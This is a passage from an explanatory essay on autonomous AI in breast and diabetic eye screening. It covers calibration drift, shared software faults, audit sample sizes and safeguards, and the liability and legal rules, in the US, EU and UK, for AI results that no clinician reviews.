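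The usual statistics would not have revealed the problem. The negative predictive value on the Philips machines was still 99.8%. The programme's radiologists had judged 6.3% of mammograms suspicious enough to discuss, so a manager comparing rates would have concluded that the AI worked best on the Philips machines.

An upgrade to the machine's own software can have a similar effect. In the Grampian region of Scotland, one such upgrade roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI would have recalled, although the AI was the same and the human readers' recall rate hardly changed. De Vries, Lip and colleagues later tested a newer version of that AI in the GEMINI study (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). The region paused all changes to its mammography machines for the seven-month study, but a permanent programme can't pause them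 indefinitely.

A threshold can also be wrong for a new population. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) used past Swedish mammograms to set the thresholds of three AI systems on one group of women and apply them to another. Thresholds set on women in their forties more than doubled the false alarms among women of all ages. With thresholds set on women aged 70 to 74, the systems found 2% to 9% fewer cancers.

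Schurz and colleagues also found that a threshold set on images from GE machines produced far too many positives on Philips images. In Switzerland, by contrast, Philips images had scored too low, so a hospital can't assume that a correction for one AI will suit another.

Poor results in a small subgroup can go unnoticed in an overall average. All three systems in the Swedish study did worst in women with the densest breasts, but there were so few of these women that excluding them made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Derek Nguyen of Duke University points out in Healthcare in Europe that few demographically diverse databases exist for training mammography AI and that the FDA doesn't require diverse data for validation.

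Changes in who gets referred are harder to document, but GEMINI comes close to an example. Routine screening found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre, perhaps because the pandemic had delayed appointments and given cancers longer to grow. If doctors started referring people at higher risk, an AI would wrongly clear more of them, even if its sensitivity stayed the same.

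Several of these changes can happen together. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. In the first two weeks, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. To explain the gap, Kelly and colleagues cite newer machines, a different mix of women, and human readers who had become more selective since 2016.

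### One fault across a whole programme

Human readers also get worse, but usually at different times. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 5,000 mammograms a year, and 7 women in 1,000 have cancer. If one radiologist starts missing half of the cancers, he misses about 17 a year. A second reader may catch some of them, and his figures will stand out from his colleagues'. If a single AI reads all 100,000 mammograms and develops the same fault, it misses 350 cancers a year, and the programme has no other reader to compare it with.

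A second reading helps because people make different mistakes. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. Software that misses 20% will miss the same cancers when run again on the same images. Two real readers together miss somewhere between 4% and 20%, since some cancers are hard for anyone to see.

People and AI also make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with the AI. The mixed pair found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but missed 40 that the humans had found. If a programme removes both humans, no reader can catch the cancers that the AI misses.

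The same problem makes yearly eye tests less protective for people with diabetes, because software that tends to miss one kind of damage may miss it again each year until the disease gets worse.

New Zealand's cervical screening register shows how long a shared fault can go on, although it involved no AI. The register started in September 2023. The Otago Daily Times' *Almost a million cervical cancer screening notifications not sent out* reports that by June 2025 the register had failed to trigger more than 800,000 notifications and had triggered but not sent another 160,000. A single rule caused more than 600,000 of the missing notifications by treating people as inactive if they hadn't used health services for three years. Few people complain about not receiving a letter they didn't know to expect. Officials said that 13,000 case reviews had so far found no sign of harm.

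One advantage of shared faults is that once a programme finds one, it can correct the software everywhere and run every stored image through it again. It can't do that for errors a radiologist made while tired. To rerun the images, the programme has to keep them and record which version of the software read each one.

### The GEMINI study without its readers

GEMINI took place within routine screening in Grampian in 2023. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they didn't recall a woman but the AI flagged her for recall, senior readers reviewed her mammogram.

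An old coding error logged the mammographers out of an IT system after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached the AI. The AI also rejected 1,260 of the examinations it did receive because they fell outside its intended use. In all, more than a third of the women had no AI reading. They all still received ordinary screening because people were reading every examination.

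Without readers, the outcome would have depended on what the computer did when no result arrived. If it held back the letters, thousands of women would have waited, and some would have called to ask why. If it sent a normal letter to everyone the AI hadn't flagged, it would have told about 51 women with cancer that they were well, based on the 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women that human readers found in the affected group. Their next invitation would have come three years later.

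The AI's results would have looked normal throughout. The women whose images went missing were about the same age as the others and had about the same cancer rate, so the AI would have flagged the usual share of the images it received. Only comparing the number of women screened with the number of results would have revealed the fault.

The AI will always reject some examinations, even when it is working properly. The published rates imply about 19 cancers among the women whose examinations were rejected, or 15 per 1,000, compared with 9.7 per 1,000 among the women the AI did assess. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that a woman without an AI result is probably cancer-free.

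Working alone, the AI would also have recalled far too many women. At the setting used in the live test, it flagged 14.6% of women, while routine screening recalled 4.5%. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged, all of whom it would have recalled without that review. They dismissed 1,290, in over half of the cases because an older mammogram looked much the same. The other 55 had further tests, which found 11 cancers.

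The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the AI before the study began, but de Vries and colleagues didn't have time to do that and get the necessary approvals, so they used thresholds from older data. This compromise was reasonable only because two people read every image.

GEMINI also simulated a way to reduce reading while keeping human labels. The AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed not to recall a woman. This cut the number of readings by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. Every mammogram still had one human reader who hadn't seen the AI's answer, so the programme could keep comparing the AI's answers with a person's.

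### How many clearances to check

A programme without readers can still ask a radiologist to check the images of a random sample of the people the AI has cleared. The sample has to be large because misses are rare.

If the AI wrongly clears a share p of the people it clears, the chance of finding no misses in n checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

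95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hospital that checks 300 clearances and finds no misses has shown only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks. If the hospital finds one miss, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of checks, so it needs about 4,700 checks to support the same claim.

In breast screening, even one missed cancer per 1,000 women cleared may be too many. The hypothetical health service that accepts 2,000 readings to find one more cancer needs a miss rate below 1 in 2,000. To show this, it needs 6,000 checks without a miss. AI clearance in Spain's AITIC trial would probably have failed such an audit, because it missed about one cancer per 1,800 women cleared.

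These figures assume that the radiologist recognises every cancer the AI missed. If she recognises only three-quarters of them, 4,000 checks are needed instead of 3,000. She should also read the sample without knowing that the AI cleared it, perhaps mixed with images it flagged, or automation bias will make the AI look safer than it is.

Each subgroup needs its own sample. An audit of 3,000 women that finds no misses may include only 90 with the densest breasts. That would show only that the miss rate in this group is below about 1 in 30. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of five subgroups would take 15,000 checks in all.

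Measuring the AI's sensitivity in a subgroup, meaning the share of cancers it catches, takes even more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their estimate of examinations may be too low, because screening found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women in their own data, and at that rate 150 to 200 cancers would take roughly 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. Their study of 115,973 women included only 21 women of mixed ethnicity with cancer.

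Few hospitals could audit every subgroup alone, so they would have to pool their results. Assess-AI, an existing programme, might help. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* says it supports monitoring of algorithms in real use.

### Safeguards and their cost

Random checks are slow, so a programme also needs faster alarms. Suppose a breast programme screens 1,000 women a week, seven of whom have cancer. The AI clears 600 of the 1,000, which saves 600 readings if each mammogram would otherwise have one reader. The times below are rough estimates for a programme of that size.

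| Safeguard | What it can reveal | Time to reveal a fault | Saved readings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match every woman to a result | Images that never reached the AI | A day | None |
| Alarm on the share flagged | A threshold that no longer suits a machine or population | One to two weeks | Almost none |
| Known test images | A bad software update | Before the update takes effect | None |
| Re-read a random 10% of clearances | Missed cancers that a radiologist can see | About three weeks if misses rise tenfold, years if they double | 10% |
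| Link to the cancer registry | Missed cancers diagnosed later | Months to three years or more | None |
| Staffed fallback | Nothing by itself, but it covers women without a result | Immediate cover | About 10% |

Matching women to results is the cheapest check and would have caught GEMINI's missing images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms. Weekly counts showed that two of them had stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the software. The fault in GEMINI affected only 29% of women, so an alarm triggered only by a count of zero would have missed it.

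Alarms on the share of positives use statistical process control, a method from manufacturing described in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Staff define a normal range and investigate anything outside it. If the AI usually flags 400 of 1,000 women a week, chance alone will rarely move that number below about 350 or above 450. Real limits should be wider, because the mix of women also varies considerably from week to week, as Kelly and colleagues found.

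The London sites found their problem in two weeks because they could compare the AI with human readers who read the same women's images. A programme without readers would have to compare the AI with past figures, so it couldn't easily tell whether the software or the population had changed. Each machine also needs its own alarm. In Switzerland, the overall flag rate would have hidden the low rate on the Philips machines.

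The programme should also count the cancers it finds. If the AI normally misses 1 cancer per 2,000 clearances, the programme will find about 27 cancers every four weeks. If misses rise tenfold, it will find about 16. This check requires no extra readings, but waiting for biopsy results may delay it by several weeks.

Testing updated software on images with known diagnoses can show whether the update has damaged it before any patients are affected. NHS breast readers already assess sets of mammograms with known diagnoses in a quality programme called PERFORMS. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) gave a commercial AI 1,200 of these mammograms and compared its results with those of 1,258 human readers. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes using an external scheme like this to compare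 two versions of one AI.

Testing the AI on stored images can't detect a problem with a new mammography machine, because the old machine took those images. De Vries and colleagues suggest that staff X-ray realistic artificial breasts, called phantoms, after any change to the equipment. This tests the machine and the AI together, but neither method detects changes in the patient population.

Random re-reading is the only safeguard in the table that checks directly for missed disease soon after the AI clears someone. At 60 checks a week, the imaginary programme would take 100 weeks to complete 6,000 checks. If misses rose tenfold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, re-reading would find the first one after about three weeks on average. By then, the AI would have cleared about ten women with cancer. If misses only doubled, the programme would need around 18,000 checks, or nearly six years, to be reasonably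 sure of detecting the change. A major software update would restart the count.

The programme could find more missed cancers by re-reading images that scored just below the threshold. It should still choose some images at random, because the AI can score a cancer far below the threshold.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes checking the AI's results with a group of other models instead of human labels. This could cover every image at once. But models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a radiologist's.

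Links to cancer registries reveal cancers that the re-reader also missed and those found at other hospitals, but only after they have been diagnosed. GEMINI screened women in 2023, but its March 2026 paper still lacked complete figures for interval cancers. At 600 clearances a week, the imaginary programme would clear more than 90,000 women in the three years before its first group had full follow-up. Registry data can therefore show whether clearance was safe, but they arrive too slowly to be relied on to stop unsafe clearance.

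These alarms are useless if nobody can take over when one goes off. At the average reading time of 59 seconds cited by De Vries and colleagues, one reader could cover a week of the programme's clearances in about ten hours. That is manageable if the programme still employs someone with the skill and the time. Taking over from AI can also make the work slower. When one of the Mayo Clinic's algorithms failed to outline the arteries of the head and neck, the typical time to complete the job rose from 19 minutes to 44.

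The programme also needs the fallback every week, because some images will always be unsuitable for the AI. If its AI rejected examinations as often as GEMINI's did, it would clear about 540 women a week instead of 600. Re-reading a tenth of those would take another 54 readings. The programme would still get about four-fifths of the expected saving, and the re-reading would keep its radiologists in practice on the images they would have to take over.

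## Who is responsible when no clinician reviewed the result

Even a well-monitored AI will wrongly clear some people, and one of them may want compensation. Suppose the 58-year-old woman's diabetic eye test finds no more than mild retinopathy. Ten months later, a blood vessel in one eye bleeds, and she loses most of the sight in that eye. A specialist looks at the old photographs and sees damage that the software missed.

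She could sue the software's maker, Digital Diagnostics; the clinic that ran the test; the doctor who ordered it; or the health system that owns the clinic and bought the software. It is hard to predict who would lose. As of 2024, courts had not yet directly addressed liability for healthcare AI, according to a chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, so lawyers have to reason from older rules.

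### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the woman must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused her injury. A doctor breaks the duty by giving worse care than a competent colleague would. In England, doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as that opinion is logically defensible (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

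When AI is assistive, the clinician is usually responsible for the decision because he could have rejected the AI's advice. The woman's doctor didn't have that choice, since he never saw the photographs and probably couldn't have graded them. He also followed accepted practice in ordering the test, which the American Diabetes Association includes in its standards of care. A claim against him would probably fail unless he made a mistake of his own, such as ignoring her complaint of new floaters.

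The clinic and the health system are normally liable for their employees' negligence. Here no employee was negligent, but the clinic or health system itself could still be. US courts expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before appointing them and every few years afterwards, and the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* suggests that a patient might argue for a similar duty to check AI. Such a check might find a problem like the one in the Swiss breast programme, where the AI missed a third of the cancers on one make of machine.

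*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes a stricter option, a duty of safe care that a hospital can't delegate to a machine. The woman could then sue a defendant with money without having to find out what went wrong inside the software. But the clinic can't improve the software, and it might stop offering the test if it had to pay for errors it couldn't prevent.

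### Product liability

Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took all possible care. The defect may be in the design, in how a particular item was made, or in inadequate warnings. If a developer trained its software mostly on white patients and didn't warn clinics that it was unreliable for other patients, a patient could argue that both the design and the warnings were defective.

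US courts have mostly been reluctant to apply these rules to medical software because they have seen it as a service that advises a doctor, who then decides. That reasoning doesn't fit the eye test, where no doctor decides, so the test's autonomy weakens the case against the doctor and strengthens the case against the developer.

The woman would still have to show that the software was defective, and a single missed case doesn't prove that. The software caught 87% of cases in its main trial, so some misses were expected. A doctor who misses a subtle sign isn't automatically negligent either. She would also have to show that a correct result would have saved her sight. If her retinopathy was only moderate on the day of the test, a specialist might only have asked her to come back in six months.

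Federal law could block her claim as well. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients can't bring state-law claims about the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device cleared through an easier route, which is open to devices substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA cleared EyeArt and AEYE-DS through that easier route. LumineticsCore went through a third, called De Novo, and according to the handbook chapter, the Court had not yet decided whether patients can sue over De Novo devices.

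Small changes to her story would point to different defendants.

| What went wrong | Who should probably answer for it |
|---|---|
| The software missed clear damage in good photographs | The developer |
| The clinic tested her even though she had reported floaters | The doctor or the clinic |
| The result was positive, but nobody arranged an appointment | The clinic |
| The photographs never reached the software, and a computer sent a normal letter | The health system |
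| An update made the software worse, and nobody noticed for a year | The developer, and the health system if it did no monitoring |

### The argument for making developers pay

The AMA wants developers of autonomous AI to carry medical liability insurance and to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, including in their contracts with users. It wants anyone who forces doctors to use an AI, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, to bear the liability instead. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution proposed by an AMA member, reprints the policy.

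Digital Diagnostics' product sheet states that the company "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms", and the handbook chapter reports that it carries malpractice insurance for the eye test. Doctors and the company both have an interest in developers accepting liability, because doctors would face fewer claims and a company that already has insurance would gain if regulators required it of competitors.

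The argument for holding the developer liable is still good, because only the developer can make the software more accurate. Suppose 10,000 people take the eye test and 10% of them have the disease. At a sensitivity of 87.2%, the software wrongly clears 128 people. If one in 200 of those people later won $300,000, claims would cost about $19 per test. Raising the sensitivity to 94% would cut that to $9, so a developer that paid the claims would have a financial reason to improve the software. A clinic that paid them could only buy a different product or stop testing.

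Buyers can also judge a product by whether its developer accepts liability. A developer that expects many errors will be more reluctant to promise compensation, and an insurer that must pay for errors has a reason to check the evidence independently.

### What the developer's promise may not cover

A company that promises to accept liability for its algorithm's "performance" hasn't necessarily promised to pay everyone the software wrongly clears. It could argue that a system that misses 13% of cases is performing as it should. A promise to compensate patients for any serious harm from a wrong result, without requiring them to prove a defect, would be worth much more to them.

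Contracts can further limit a developer's responsibility. Saenz and colleagues, one of whom works for Digital Diagnostics, note that developers may negotiate a cap on their total liability to a hospital and may require the hospital to cover claims that are the hospital's fault.

Insurance has limits too, and faulty software can produce many claims at once. If a bad update led to 100 successful claims of $300,000 each, a policy that pays at most $10 million a year would cover a third of the $30 million total. If the company couldn't pay the rest, patients would go without compensation or sue the clinics. Some patients might not discover the harm for years, by which time the company might no longer exist.

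Clinics can also misuse the software. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises a rule proposed by Michael Abràmoff, the founder of Digital Diagnostics, and his colleagues. Under this rule, the developer is responsible for harm when a clinic uses the device properly and for its authorised purpose, and the clinic is responsible for using it properly. This division is sensible if the developer makes the device's limits clear and builds in obvious checks, such as a question about floaters before the software accepts a photograph. Such a check prevents more harm than a warning deep in a manual.

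*Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening* would limit the developer's liability to the diseases its software claims to detect. If the woman had glaucoma, Digital Diagnostics wouldn't owe her anything for missing it. That seems fair if someone told her the test covered only diabetic eye disease. If nobody did, the clinic should be responsible for the misunderstanding.

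The developer also shouldn't be held responsible when a clinic fails to act on a correct result. If developers were liable for everything that happened after a test, clinics would have less reason to phone patients who missed their appointments.

Liability also doesn't account for the people a test helps. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the ten the AI wrongly cleared could sue, but people who never got a test probably wouldn't. A developer that pays for its errors but earns nothing extra for reaching untested patients may avoid poor districts, where the case for autonomy is strongest. Public programmes could solve this by sharing the cost of claims or paying them from a compensation fund.

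### Supervising AI like a nurse practitioner

A health service could require someone to supervise the AI, instead of deciding who pays after an error. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) models such a scheme on the rules for nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. Some US states let them diagnose and prescribe independently, while others require a written agreement with a collaborating doctor or direct supervision by one.

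Under the scheme, the FDA would put each autonomous product at one of three levels:

- Independent: the product works without a doctor's oversight, but only for authorised tasks and patients.
- Collaborative: a doctor at the clinic writes a protocol that sets how much to check and which functions to switch on. For software that treats ear infections, the doctor might check every tenth prescription and all prescriptions for children.
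- Supervisory: a doctor reviews every decision before it takes effect, so the product is no longer autonomous.

The scheme has an advantage over relying on lawsuits, because a doctor monitoring a faulty system might stop it before it hurts many people. Morrell and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.5% of medical device incidents are reported. A named doctor with a duty to look for errors should find more of them than patients would.

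But the scheme would rule out some of the best uses of autonomy. Morrell and colleagues suggest that products for "serious" conditions should need at least a collaborating doctor, who must work at the clinic and specialise in the same field as the product. Diabetic eye disease probably counts as serious, because lost sight rarely comes back. A general practice would then need an eye doctor on its staff to use a test meant for places without one. Software for "critical" conditions would need a doctor to review every result, so AI couldn't clear mammograms alone if that category included cancer.

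The comparison with nurses is also imperfect, because a nurse practitioner can notice that a patient is unusually ill and ask for help, even with a problem nobody anticipated, while the eye software can recognise only the problems its designers built it to detect. Checking every tenth result in a small clinic would also reveal little about rare errors, since auditing for them takes thousands of checks.

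A better version would let a remote specialist supervise many clinics and pool their results. Morrell and colleagues do not resolve how supervision would affect malpractice claims. A doctor who agrees to supervise might become liable for missing errors, so few doctors may volunteer unless the developer's promise covers them too.

### What the law allows in December 2026

No major law in the US, the EU or the UK bans autonomous diagnosis in general, but some make it very difficult for particular tests.

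| Law | Effect on autonomous diagnosis |
|---|---|
| US device law | Permits it for each product's authorised use |
| EU medical device rules | Permit it for certified products |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Leaves it open |
| EU data protection law | Permits it under certain conditions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Permits it but makes it easier to sue developers |
| UK radiation rules | Probably forbid it for X-rays |

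The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, which can include giving a result without a doctor. It doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine, so a doctor may use the device on patients outside that use, at greater legal risk. State laws on medical practice can add restrictions. Federal rules, however, require every mammogram report to name the qualified physician who interpreted the images, so an AI that cleared mammograms without a physician would need a change in those rules as well as an authorisation.

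The EU's medical device rules also assess a product for its stated purpose. If a wrong result could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in Class III, as DERM does. Certification doesn't settle who pays for errors. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* notes that EU law doesn't scale liability directly to the autonomy declared in a product's certification.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the duties on high-risk AI in medical devices don't apply until 2 August 2028.

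It is unclear whether the EU AI Act requires someone to look at every result. Article 14 expressly requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That suggests a screening programme could comply by having staff who monitor the AI, audit samples and can switch it off. However, staff cannot override a result they never see, so a regulator might demand more.

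EU data protection law generally requires the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, for "solely" automated decisions that use health data. A doctor's signature on the result may not avoid this restriction. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a computer-generated score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

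The new Product Liability Directive should help injured patients more. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and developers can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Patients must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume either point if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the point is likely. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* is therefore too broad when it says that victims no longer have to prove a specific defect in the algorithm. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate AI liability proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence.

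In the UK, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, require employers to ensure that staff record a clinical evaluation of each medical X-ray, and reserve such tasks for people with adequate training. Lawyers and radiologists commonly take this to mean that software can't read X-rays alone. The regulations don't mention AI, so an employer could argue that a radiologist who sets the software's threshold and audits its results is evaluating the images, but this argument is weak because the duty applies to each exposure. Photographs of the eye and skin involve no ionising radiation, so the regulations don't prevent the AI software DERM from discharging skin patients in England.

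### What a patient should hear

Before the test, patients should hear that a computer will decide the result without a doctor checking it, which disease it looks for, and what will happen if it finds something. Afterwards, patients whose result is negative need to know that the test misses some cases and which symptoms they should come back for. The woman with diabetes might hear: "The computer found no diabetic damage that needs a specialist now. It misses about one case in eight, and it doesn't check for other eye diseases. Call us at once if your sight changes."

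Berz argues that patients don't need to understand how an AI works but should know when it plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis, especially if it largely replaces a professional's judgment. If a developer knows that its AI does worse for a certain group of patients, those patients may have a right under English law to be told about the extra risk. Berz thinks the position may be different if nobody has tested the AI in that group. This could reward developers for not testing. A patient with dark skin would surely want to know if there is hardly any evidence that a skin cancer AI works for people like her.

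Products sold directly to consumers need clearer explanations, because no doctor or nurse is there to correct a misunderstanding. Chia, Beck and colleagues (2026) warn that consumers may not understand the risks and possible errors of AI when companies take over diagnosis from doctors.

### Human review for those who ask

AMA policy would let patients ask for a clinician's review when AI affects their care. Suppose a breast screening programme tests 100,000 women a year and its AI clears 60,000 of them without a human reader. In the study presented in Vienna, 14% of skin patients declined the AI's decision. If the same share of the cleared women asked for a radiologist's review, the programme would need 8,400 extra readings, which would take 140 hours at about a minute each. It would still keep 86% of the saving in readings, so the right is workable at this scale.

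Review on request would catch few errors. If the AI cleared 60,000 women and missed one cancer in every 2,000, 30 women would have a missed cancer. Only about four of them would be among the 14% who asked for a review, and the radiologist might miss some of those. Women who feel well and have a clear result have little reason to ask. Those who do may be better educated or more used to dealing with hospitals, so the women at greatest risk could benefit least. A random audit is a fairer way to look for missed cancers, and the programme needs one even if it offers review on request.

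The right matters more as a condition of consent, because agreeing to an AI's decision means little if the only alternative is no test or a wait of several months. In the EU, a programme that relies on patients' explicit consent therefore needs enough readers for the people who refuse. A programme without readers would need a law that permits automated decisions and protects patients in other ways, such as offering a sputum test to anyone who doubts a clear chest X-ray.
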